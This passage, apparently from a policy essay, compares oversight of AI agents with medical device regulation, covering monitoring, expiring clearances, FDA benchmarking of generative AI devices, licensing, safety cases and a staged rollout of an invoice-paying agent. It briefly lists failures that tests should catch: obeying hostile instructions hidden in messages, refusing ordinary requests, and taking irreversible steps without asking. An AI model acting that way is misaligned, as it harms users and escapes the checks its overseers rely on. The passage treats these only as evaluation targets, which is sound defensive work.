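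But a log only records what an agent did, and someone still has to judge whether it was right. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and asks an agent to send future payments to a new bank account. The payments will look ordinary in the log until the real supplier complains weeks later. The people who could recognize the mistake may also be unable to see the log. The developer may have promised not to read its customers' data, and each customer sees only its own small share of the failures.

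The speed of withdrawal matters because an agent keeps causing harm until somebody stops it. The expected number of harmful events is the failure rate, times the number of tasks a day, times the number of days before withdrawal. Take the agent from earlier that fails in 1 of 10,000 tasks and handles 200,000 a day. If its developer detects the fault and withdraws the agent after three days, the result is:

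1/10,000 × 200,000 × 3 = 60 harmful events

If the developer needed a month to detect the failures, there would be 600 events, and if it needed only an hour, there would probably be one or none. Halving the detection time prevents as much harm as halving the failure rate, which is the best argument for spending money on monitoring. Whether 60 events are acceptable depends on what they are. Sixty duplicate calendar invitations are a nuisance, but sixty deleted customer databases could ruin several companies, and withdrawing the agent would not bring the data back.

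The example also assumes that failures are spread thinly over time, but many software faults arrive all at once with an update. A faulty batch of catheters reaches patients gradually as hospitals use up their stock, whereas a developer can give every customer the same faulty agent on the same morning. If the update causes harm in one task in ten, there will be more than 800 harmful events in the first hour. Monitoring would probably detect such an obvious fault quickly, but only after it had harmed some customers.

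Incident reporting could help companies learn from each other's failures. An agent that counts as a medical device comes under the FDA's reporting rules. California's SB 53 also requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The term mostly covers events involving death, bodily injury or a risk of catastrophe. It would almost certainly not cover an agent paying sixty invoices to the wrong people, so a business that wants to hear about failures of that size should ask for such reports in its contract with the developer.

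### Clearances that expire

Giving approvals an expiry date would make it harder for a company to take the lighter review and then neglect the monitoring. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Sixty of them had been recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The paper suggests that the FDA could either require studies in patients before clearance or issue "time-limited clearances that lapse without confirmatory data".

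They give the idea one sentence and do not work out a scheme. At present, a device stays on sale unless somebody acts, and GAO's report shows how much an overstretched agency leaves undone. If the clearance expired, the device would leave the market unless the maker produced the evidence. The main advantage is that the maker would then have a strong reason to collect the data on time, even without a reminder from the FDA.

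Whether this worked would depend on the details. A fixed period of a year might produce millions of records for a popular agent and almost none for one that a few small firms use, so the deadline should probably depend partly on the number of tasks completed. The regulator would have to settle in advance which results count as confirmation. Otherwise, the maker could report only on its most satisfied customers. Expiry also makes little sense for an implant that is already in a patient's body. And by the deadline, hospitals might depend on the product so heavily that the regulator would grant an extension whatever the data showed.

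Ending an agent's access is easier than removing an implant, and a company can try temporary approval without a new law. A wholesaler could give an agent access to its purchasing account that expires automatically after 90 days. To renew it, a manager would have to compare a sample of the agent's orders with what the warehouse needed. The wholesaler should also keep someone on staff who can place the orders, or the manager will have little choice but to renew.

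## The case for requiring evidence from real use before full deployment

An agent with temporary access still acts without supervision from its first day. A more cautious approach is to give an agent that passes its tests a supervised trial on real work, and to deploy it fully only if the trial goes well. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices gives the most detailed official account of how this might work.

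That paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and the FDA says it does not convey what evidence the agency proposes to expect in future applications. It may still matter, because a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends the exercise to inform later guidance, and the agency has little experience to build on. The spokesperson said it has authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI but none that uses generative AI. Innolitics points to a near exception from December 2025, when the agency cleared an UpDoc product that talks with patients through a language model but follows a fixed protocol underneath.

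### An exam in ten parts

Examiners sample medical students' knowledge and judgment rather than testing them on every patient they might see, and the students then treat patients under supervision. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for generative AI devices. It would start with benchmarking, which runs the device through many standard cases without involving patients.

| Group | What the device should do | Examples of failure |
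| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Recognize danger and escalate it | Reassuring a patient who has chest pain, or sending everyone to the emergency room |
| Safety | Stay within its job | Obeying a hostile instruction hidden in a message, or refusing ordinary requests |
| Safety | Admit uncertainty | Sounding confident about outdated advice |
| Clinical proficiency | Know the medicine | Missing a drug interaction |
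| Clinical proficiency | Gather and analyze information | Settling on a diagnosis before asking follow-up questions |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculate correctly | Confusing units, or accepting an impossible body weight |
| Clinical proficiency | Communicate well | Using words the patient can't follow, or pressuring the patient |
| Generalizability | Give consistent answers | Changing its advice when the patient rewords the question |
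| Generalizability | Work for different groups | Doing worse with some accents or dialects |
| Agents only | Plan and act safely | Overlooking a tool's error, or taking an irreversible step without asking a person |

The element for agents includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions. For example, an agent that orders drugs would have to ask before it sent an order to the pharmacy. Passing a test of this behavior shows that the agent usually asks. A hospital can get a firmer guarantee by not giving the agent permission to send orders, because the pause then doesn't depend on the agent recognizing which actions are irreversible.

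All of these tests apply to the finished product, "and not the foundation model standing alone", in the FDA's words. A foundation model is the general-purpose model a device maker builds on, often under contract with another company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a device's prompts, guardrails, user interface and the sources it looks up can affect its performance. A model that scores well by itself can still give bad advice in a product that looks up an outdated dosing guideline.

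However, the device maker may know little about the model inside its product. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer would describe the model's design, training data and known failures in health care. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the FDA's system for drugs, where the manufacturer of a gel capsule can tell the agency what is in it without telling the drug company. The file would not authorize the model for any use, and the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

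If an evaluation's questions are public, the model may have seen them in training, and a high score may partly reflect memorization. The FDA asks whether outside organizations could keep secret sets of questions and run parts of the assessment. It would want the graders, including any AI models, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

### From old records to live patients

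Benchmarking "may not fully establish" how a device will perform in real clinical use, so the FDA would add a second part, clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients. The program from earlier that chats with diabetes patients about insulin could go through them as follows:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the program on questions that real patients asked in the past.
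2. In a shadow deployment, the program answers new questions as they arrive, but the clinic only records the answers and nobody acts on them.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the program, perhaps leaving out a symptom unless it asks.
4. Clinicians judge how the program handled real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or the program gave the advice.
5. In a prospective study, patients use the program and researchers follow what happens to them, sometimes in a randomized trial.

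The agency says that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Covington points out that the paper does not say how much evidence each level of risk would require.

Shadow deployment tests an agent on real work, and the agent's mistakes harm nobody. But it tests the beginning of a task better than the end. If an agent drafts an email to a supplier about a price, nobody sends it, so the agent never has to deal with a reply. The trial also can't show how staff would react to the agent's proposals.

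The maker and the regulator must also agree on what to compare the results with. For questions without a single right answer, the FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The agency also raises the possibility of using the care patients would get without the device, according to Wilson Sonsini. That may be a delayed appointment or no care at all. The choice can determine whether the device passes, because a program slightly worse than a specialist may still be far better than waiting three months to see one.

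Sample size is a harder problem. Lenz calls the five methods reasonable but expects difficulty with the number of cases and the statistics. Say a clinic wants to be 95% confident that the insulin program gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no dangerous advice in *n* conversations would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is about 3,000. The clinic therefore needs about 3,000 conversations with no dangerous advice. If one conversation does contain dangerous advice, it needs about 4,700 in total. For a limit of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 conversations with no dangerous advice.

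Experts would have to read every output. Innolitics suggests that people instead mark 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and use those to train an AI judge for the rest. If 10 of the 10,000 are dangerous and the judge is right 95% of the time, it will wrongly flag about 500 safe outputs, which people will have to read to find the dangerous ones. That is still much less work than reading everything, as long as the judge does not miss the dangerous outputs. But the 1,000 marked outputs probably include only one or two dangerous ones, which is far too few to check whether the judge misses them.

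A trial can also outlast the product. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a one-year study will describe a model that nobody uses. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate with their suppliers for a fixed version and notice of changes. Device makers could then rerun the benchmarks on a replacement and put it through a shorter trial. Much of what the first trial revealed about the workplace, such as late records or staff who ignore warnings, would still apply to the new model, though the old error rate might not.

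Business groups worry about the burden of requiring such evidence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, although it says this of errors "in either direction". The less burdensome methods address part of this concern. A shadow deployment needs staff time and access to live data, but it doesn't require recruiting patients or waiting years for their health to change.

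### Licensing AI like a clinician

Some researchers take the comparison with doctors further and want to license clinical AI. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) argues that the FDA's rules for software suit narrow tasks, whereas generative models can work across many areas of medicine. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, JAMA, 2026) also proposes licensing, for agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case.

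Bergman described the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and take any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as doctors do in residency, until it had performed adequately with a set number of patients. Its license would cover a defined scope in that setting, so it might, for example, take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The license would expire after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it.

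An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the medical licensing exam in 2023, when few people would have let it treat patients alone. Exams are informative about human candidates partly because anyone who can answer hard questions about kidney failure will also notice that two patients have the same surname. Software may answer the questions correctly but miss the shared surname, so the supervised period has to provide more of the evidence than it does for a doctor. Bergman also wants hospitals to check the AI on their own patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, showed that good reports from a vendor do not guarantee good results at a particular hospital.

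Bressman and colleagues also propose a disciplinary system, which Penn LDI sets out in a table. A board would hear complaints and could put an AI system on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke its license. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for harm while the license was restricted, but the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy. This would give developers a good reason not to seek autonomy too early.

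One weakness of the licensing proposal is that the license would apply to the base model, according to CHLPI, a health law center at Harvard. The FDA's focus on the finished product seems better, for the reasons Wilson Sonsini gives. Under the proposal, hospital committees would still vet each installation, but a small clinic may not have such a committee.

The proposals also differ on who should judge. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Bressman and colleagues would divide the work among the FDA, selected health systems, state medical boards and a new federal board. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that Patel and Blumenthal, who made a similar proposal in JAMA Health Forum, left open whether the FDA or a public-private board should certify the tools. An editorial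 in JAMA Internal Medicine, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, lists finding enough regulatory expertise as a practical problem.

Doctors on a licensing board might also want to keep out software that competes with them. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, addresses this with a finding that regulations must not protect the economic interests of human incumbents.

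The supervised stage requires clinicians' time, which is scarce. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, told Craven that it is unrealistic to expect exhausted clinicians to audit every output in the long term. That is a reason to end the stage once it has produced enough evidence, but not to skip it.

Utah has already gone further than a supervised trial by letting software from the company Doctronic prescribe some drugs autonomously, under a program that relaxes rules for experiments. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called this a flawed playbook, and in the Penn LDI interview urged states to set clear standards instead of letting developers dictate the terms.

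### Amodei's plan for frontier developers

FDA review and licensing both concern AI that does a particular kind of work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes requirements for the companies that build the most capable models, regardless of how customers use them. Its five principles are risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

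The embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could see evidence that a visiting tester might miss, such as a troubling result that the company left out of its report. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, shows that this kind of regulation has different triggers from product approval. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover models above the same 10²⁵-operation threshold as the bill Sacks criticized, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model could meet every requirement and still be very bad at paying invoices, and the rules would not cover a dangerous invoice agent built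 on a small model. Bergman made a similar objection to a White House order on voluntary review of frontier models, saying that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

But product trials can't replace Amodei's plan either. A supervised trial works by letting small failures happen where people can catch them. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, the evidence has to come before any use. Some of the dangers that worry Amodei could also arise in the laboratory, before there is a product to try.

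Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026) had already responded to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Outside testing and a government with the power to refuse permission partly address Karpf's question, provided the testers do not depend on the developer's goodwill for their next contract.

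### The safety case

Trials and risk assessments produce evidence, but someone still has to explain why it is enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. In 2014 the FDA recommended that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into the body, include a safety case in their 510(k) submissions.

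A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this agent will not pay money into a fraudster's account", and breaks it into parts that someone can check. The parts might be that the agent has no permission to add a bank account, that staff confirm every change of account by phone, and that the payment software rejects any account that isn't on the list. To gather evidence for these, a technician can try to add an account with the agent's login, and an auditor can compare the phone records with the changes. None of this evidence depends on the agent's test score, so this part of the case still holds if the model changes.

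Starting from a claim also helps with a gap that Lenz finds in the FDA paper. The paper discusses how to measure a device against a standard, but not how its maker should work out the design requirements behind that standard. Lenz thinks that question should arguably come first. It does come first in a safety case, because people have to state a claim before they can choose the evidence for it.

The main danger is that the people who write the argument usually want the product to launch. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case, a written argument that an aircraft is safe, for its Nimrod when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

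A safety case therefore needs to be challenged by someone who can see the evidence and has no stake in the launch. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. A company that only buys an agent could give this role to its internal auditor. The auditor should be able to delay the launch, because otherwise managers can note the objection and launch anyway.

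### A staged deployment for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler receives 3,000 invoices a month, of which 2,000 are for $500 or less and average $200. Its clerks make about 12 wrong payments a month, mostly duplicates and wrong amounts. The company wants an agent to take over the routine payments. In its safety case, the company claims that the agent will make no more mistakes than the clerks and that any fraud losses will stay within what the company can afford.

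| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Process old invoices in a sandbox | It passes on 1,000 past invoices and on planted duplicates, false bank details and hidden instructions |
| Shadow deployment, one month | Read live invoices and record what it would pay | No wrong bank account in 3,000 invoices, and no more wrong payments than the clerks |
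| Approval, one month | Prepare payments for a clerk to release | No wrong bank account in another 3,000 invoices, and the clerk catches planted errors |
| Limited deployment, three months | Pay invoices of up to $500 from known suppliers, to a total of $25,000 a day, and prepare the rest for a clerk | Suppliers' statements match the payments, with no wrong accounts and no more wrong payments than the clerks made |
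| Full deployment | Pay invoices of up to $5,000 from known suppliers, within a higher daily total | Renewal every year, and a new trial when the model, tools or permissions change |

Staff keep control of new suppliers and changes of bank account at every stage.

In the shadow month, the agent and the clerks will sometimes disagree, and a third person has to find out who was right. Say the clerks make 12 mistakes and the agent makes 6. If they were equally good, the agent would still make 6 or fewer of the 18 mistakes about 12% of the time. The result does not prove that the agent is better, but it is encouraging enough to justify the next stage, in which a clerk still releases every payment.

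The $500 limit is based on the evidence about wrong accounts. After 6,000 invoices without a wrong account, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 2,000, by the same calculation as for the insulin program. With 2,000 small invoices a month, it would average at most one wrong account a month, with a loss of up to $500. If the three months of limited deployment add another 9,000 clean invoices, the rate is probably below one in 5,000. The company can then raise the limit to $5,000 and expect to lose no more than about $3,000 a month.

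These figures assume that next month's invoices will resemble last month's. They may not, because fraudsters will change tactics once they learn that software pays the small invoices without a clerk. Even then, the daily limit caps the loss at $25,000 a day. The company should also wait before calling the limited stage a success, since a supplier who hasn't been paid may take 60 days to complain.

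If the agent saves $6,000 worth of clerks' time a month, the shadow and approval months together cost up to $12,000 in delayed savings. The wholesaler can probably afford this. A shop with 50 invoices a month would need five years to collect 3,000, so it should keep the payment limits low and ask the developer for combined results from similar customers.

If the developer replaces the model halfway through limited deployment, the new model can run in shadow for a month while the old one keeps paying invoices. Both will process the same invoices, so their mistakes will be easy to compare. If the developer withdraws the old model at once, the clerks will have to go back to releasing every payment themselves until the new one has passed. The wholesaler should therefore insist on a contract that requires at least a month's notice before a model is withdrawn.

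## What device recalls show about evidence gathered before sale

The wholesaler's two months of trials cost up to $12,000 in delayed savings, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent later failures. AI agents are too new for their history to show whether trials do this. Medical devices, however, have entered the US market with very different amounts of evidence since 1976, and the FDA publishes device recalls, so researchers can check whether devices with better evidence had fewer recalls. The results give trials only limited support. Among high-risk devices, most features of the evidence did not predict recalls. AI devices with clinical studies did have fewer recalls, but part of that difference probably has other causes.

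### High-risk devices and their trials

*Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this question. It covers serious recalls up to July 2025 among 193 devices that went through FDA premarket approval (PMA) between 2014 and 2023. About half were cardiovascular devices, and 72% were implants. Serious recalls affected 68 of the 193 (the "more than a third" mentioned earlier), and 20 devices had at least one Class I recall. The researchers compared devices with and without recalls by device type, route through the FDA and pivotal study (the main trial behind an application).

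Most of these features made no detectable difference. The main exception among trial features was the use of a control group. Craven reports Class I recalls for 33.3% of devices whose pivotal study had no controls, 12.4% of those whose controls came from outside the study period, and 6.3% of those with a control group treated at the same time. This pattern rests on only 20 devices, and comparing enough features will turn up a few such differences by chance. Researchers may also do without a control group when patients are too ill to go untreated, and devices for such patients are probably riskier regardless of trial design. Life-supporting devices had Class I recalls about five times as often as the others.

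A study of 193 devices can reliably detect only large effects, so the lack of other differences does not show that evidence is useless. Suppose half the devices had strong trials and a true recall rate of 30%, while the other half had weak trials and a true recall rate of 40%. A study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten.

All 193 devices had also passed the FDA's review. Much of a trial's benefit comes from stopping bad devices or sending them back for redesign. Recall lists don't capture this benefit because they include only devices that reached the market.

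The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years among recalled devices, but the pivotal studies followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. The gap is probably wider than this, because the newest devices had been on sale for little more than a year and a half when data collection ended, and any later recalls will raise the median time to recall.

Of the recalls, 71.7% had causes that were already present before sale, and only 10.6% had causes that arose afterwards. The most common causes were design or selection problems (37.2%) and process control (18.6%), which is roughly how consistently the factory makes each unit. Trials can miss a flaw that is present before sale, so these figures don't show that better trials would have caught most of the faults. Suppose the insulation on a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, is slightly too thin and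 wears through after three years of bending. Every unit has the flaw from the first day, so an investigator would rightly call it a premarket cause, but a nine-month trial would not find it, however many patients took part. A machine that bends the wire 100 million times, about as often as a heart beats in three years, might expose the flaw in a few weeks.

Longer trials would catch some of these faults too, but even a trial of 2.6 years would have ended before half of the recalls began. It would also have delayed patients' access to the other two-thirds of the devices, which had no serious recall, by about two more years.

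Faults can appear sooner in an agent than in a pacemaker. The wholesaler's agent handles 3,000 invoices a month, so a fault that affects one invoice in 1,000 will probably appear within weeks. Faults tied to the calendar take longer, because the agent won't reach its first year-end until December. Testers can look for these faults earlier by setting the sandbox's clock to December and giving the agent last year's invoices, which serves the same purpose as the bending machine.

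### Why approved devices have more recalls than cleared ones

Dubin and colleagues found that devices with PMA were recalled more often than devices with 510(k) clearance. PMA requires clinical evidence and 510(k) clearance usually does not, so devices with PMA should be recalled less often if trials prevent recalls. They tested this by following 310 devices with PMA and 28,246 with 510(k) clearance, all of which reached the market between 2008 and 2017, until the end of 2019.

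| | PMA | 510(k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 32.0% | 12.6% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 5.8% | 0.9% |

They also calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur among devices that haven't yet had one. The ratio for PMA devices relative to 510(k) devices was 2.7 for all recalls and 7.3 for Class I recalls alone.

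PMA devices are riskier to begin with, and a fault in a replacement heart valve is likely to lead to a more serious recall than a fault in a wheelchair. Their recall record therefore doesn't show that trials make devices worse.

Among devices cleared through the 510(k) route, the risk of recall also appears to depend heavily on the type of device. According to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, 6.2% of 3,194 cleared plastic surgery devices were recalled, compared with 11.4% of all other cleared devices. Implants and fixation devices had three times the recall rate of lasers and similar equipment.

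PMA devices are also monitored more closely after sale. Their makers more often have to run further studies, and closer study finds more faults. In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, 40.0% of devices with a required post-approval study had serious recalls, compared with 22.6% of the others. The FDA may have ordered those studies because it was already worried about the devices, or the studies may have found faults that would otherwise have been missed. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them using these figures.

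Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that 510(k) devices were the more dangerous group, partly because they studied only recalled devices. Zuckerman and colleagues, for example, reported in 2011 that 71% of high-risk recalls involved 510(k) devices. But these devices make up about 99% of those coming to market, so their share of high-risk recalls was lower than their share of new devices.

Healio's *Premarket research not conducted for many CV devices* (2024) describes a study with the same limitation. See and colleagues examined 157 cardiovascular devices with Class I recalls and found that only 6.2% of those with 510(k) clearance had undergone clinical testing before sale. But few 510(k) devices undergo clinical testing anyway, so we can't tell whether 6.2% is unusually low without the figure for similar devices that were not recalled.

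The recall rate also depends on what counts as a device. Somberg and colleagues counted nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval over nine years and put the probability of a Class I recall at 0.45%. Dubin and colleagues counted 310 over ten years and put the risk at about 6%. Dubin's group suspects that the larger count treated each supplement, or approved change to an existing device, as a new product. An AI developer could make its record look better in the same way. If it updated one agent twenty times and had one serious failure, it could report that 5% of its releases failed instead of reporting that its only agent did.

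Changes after approval may cause some recalls. Schmitt (2023), in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests*, reports that supplements were associated with a roughly 30% higher risk of recall. The FDA's database lists a recall under the original approval even if a later change introduced the fault. A good trial of the first version can therefore appear to have failed when nobody had tested the version that broke.

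### AI devices with and without clinical studies

Comparing AI devices with one another avoids some of these problems, because nearly all of them went through 510(k) review, and some had clinical studies while others did not. Lee and colleagues, mentioned earlier for suggesting that clearances expire, compared recalls, as did *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports of harm and malfunction that reach the FDA.

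| Study | AI devices | What the researchers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | Odds of a recall without reported clinical validation, relative to devices with it | 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Share with a recall, without and with a clinical study | 7.8% and 2.6%, before adjusting for other differences |
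| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | Hazard of a first report of harm or malfunction with clinical testing, relative to devices without it | 0.43 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.75) |

All three results favor clinical evidence, but they are not independent, because the researchers started from successive versions of the same FDA list and many of the same devices appear in each study.

Hardware may explain part of the difference. An "AI device" can be a program that reads scans or a whole scanner that contains AI. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the standalone programs. A scanner can have a faulty cable or an overheating part that has nothing to do with its AI. If scanners also tend to come to market without clinical studies, the lack of a study will appear to cause recalls that are due to the hardware.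 Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware.

Ren and colleagues did adjust for it, along with many other features, and most of the difference disappeared. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it didn't. Their data included only 43 recalled devices, so both estimates are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%.

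The adjustment may also have removed too much, because the features it accounted for included problems that users and makers had reported after sale. If a weak study lets a faulty program onto the market and the program causes problems that lead to a recall, comparing only devices with similar problems will hide part of the damage done by the weak study.

Li and colleagues called their analysis exploratory. They had a language model read the FDA's public summaries and decide whether each device had been through clinical testing. On a sample, its answers matched human readers' answers 81% of the time. Random mistakes of this kind usually make a real association look weaker. The summaries also leave out much of what a company submits, so some devices without a reported study may have had one that the public can't see. The same applies to the other two studies.

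Clinical studies could plausibly help, because wrong results are a common reason for recalls of AI devices. Lee and colleagues matched 60 recalled devices to 182 recall events, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. A study that compares a program's answers with confirmed diagnoses should catch some of these errors, though it would do little about physical faults such as a cracked probe.

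Recalled devices that had been tested in a prospective trial, on patients treated after the study began, averaged 2.0 recalls each. Those tested on past data averaged 1.9, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. Prospective trials therefore did not look clearly better than tests on old records, but these averages cover only devices that had a recall, so they don't show whether a prospective trial makes a first recall less likely. For the wholesaler, they weakly support starting with old invoices, which are the cheapest evidence to collect.

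Devices were about twice as likely to have a first recall in the year after clearance as in each of the next two years, on average, which is another reason for care in the first months. Lee and colleagues calculated that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year and 93.5% had none after three. About 3.4% therefore had their first recall in the first year, against an average of about 1.6% in each of the next two. Unlike the finding that 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance, these figures correct for how new many of the devices were. A device cleared in 2024 had no time to have a late recall, which partly explains the 43%.

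Together, these studies make it reasonable to ask for a clinical study before an AI device goes on sale, but they don't justify promising that this will cut recalls by any particular amount.

### What recalls miss

Differences in recall counts between companies are hard to interpret because the counts partly reflect how hard each company looks for faults. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies had 53% of the AI devices but 92% of the recall events, and suggested that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Public companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to follow up complaints.

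The reports behind recalls are often poor. The FDA said it had ended its Alternative Summary Reporting program in 2019. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study that found the agency kept accepting summaries of harmful events through exemptions it never made public. In 38% of the summary reports, the maker had entered "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11% were wrongly labeled as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

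Makers also choose how to classify an event. Li and colleagues describe a 78-year-old stroke patient who could not understand speech and kept moving her head during an MRI scan. A technician went in to ask her to lie still and found that she had vomited and stopped breathing, and she died. According to the report, the head coil and the camera's position had hidden her distress. The maker filed the event as an injury, but all four people who reviewed the report for the study thought it should count as a death.

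The FDA's recall classes can be misleading about harm. Dubin and colleagues note that DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant had only a Class II recall, yet it did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a Class I recall. A study of recalls also counts the contraceptive implant Essure and laparoscopic morcellators as successes, because neither was formally recalled. Bayer took Essure off the market without a recall. Morcellators are surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body, and they can spread cells that may be cancerous.

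Software makes this worse because a company can correct it without asking customers to return anything. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that nobody had labeled as recalls. An agent's developer might fix a dangerous fault overnight and describe the update as "improved reliability". A customer who counted only announced incidents would then think the agent had a clean record. The wholesaler should ask for a list of the faults each update corrects.

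### Devices that work as designed but may not help

A device can also work as its maker intended without making anyone healthier. Recalls rarely reveal this because nothing has broken. The Epic Sepsis Model, the infection-warning program, was in use at more than half of US hospitals. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Staff who respond to that many alerts have less time for other patients, but they may not consider the program defective.

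The figures on sepsis come from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They searched for registered clinical trials linked to every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Most of the trials measured accuracy or another stand-in for health. Only three had a main outcome that patients would feel directly, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had any registered trial.

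The count of three is striking but narrow, because Abulibdeh and colleagues counted a trial only if its main measure was a patient outcome. They found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that companies never registered or linked. They also didn't compare these devices with other kinds, which may have equally little evidence about patient outcomes. The team acknowledged in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that the lack of public evidence does not prove the FDA is neglecting its job. Cajas Ordóñez advised radiologists to treat clearance as the start of due diligence.

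Some devices don't need a trial of patient outcomes. If a program makes a scan sharper, a study of whether doctors read the scan more accurately is probably enough, because a difference in survival would take years and thousands of patients to detect. A program that decides who goes to intensive care should be tested on patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose trials of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals after clearance. Requiring this of every AI device seems excessive, but it seems reasonable for programs that strongly influence treatment.

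It is usually easier for a business to measure the outcome it cares about. The wholesaler wants to pay the right suppliers the right amounts with less staff time. An agent may pay every invoice correctly and still save no staff time if clerks spend their mornings answering its questions. The wholesaler should therefore record the clerks' hours as well as the mistakes during the trial.

### A fairer comparison

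The best way to test whether a trial prevents later failures would be to choose at random which of several similar products must go through it, then count failures the same way for all of them. Regulators can't realistically do this with heart valves. The closest substitute in the device record is Rogers's study of device types that the FDA moved to a lower class, which measured hospitalizations instead of recalls. Its results were mixed, and the reclassification changed companies' legal liability as well as the evidence they needed.

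An agent's developer could run the experiment with its customers. Suppose 200 companies want an invoice agent that has passed its evaluation. Half, chosen at random, let it make small payments immediately, and the other half run it in shadow for a month first. All use the same payment limits, and the developer checks payments against suppliers' statements for six months after each company's start date. The developer must still count companies that abandon the agent after the shadow month, because the trial is partly meant to help customers decide against the agent.

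If each company has 3,000 invoices a month, each group will receive 1.8 million in six months. At the clerks' error rate of 12 in 3,000, each group would make about 7,200 wrong payments. Differences between companies would make the result less precise than these numbers suggest, but it should still show whether the shadow month makes a large difference to the number of ordinary mistakes. A fraud that succeeds once in a million invoices would occur only about twice in each group, too rarely to show whether the shadow month had prevented any.

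## Whether approval can be inherited from an earlier product

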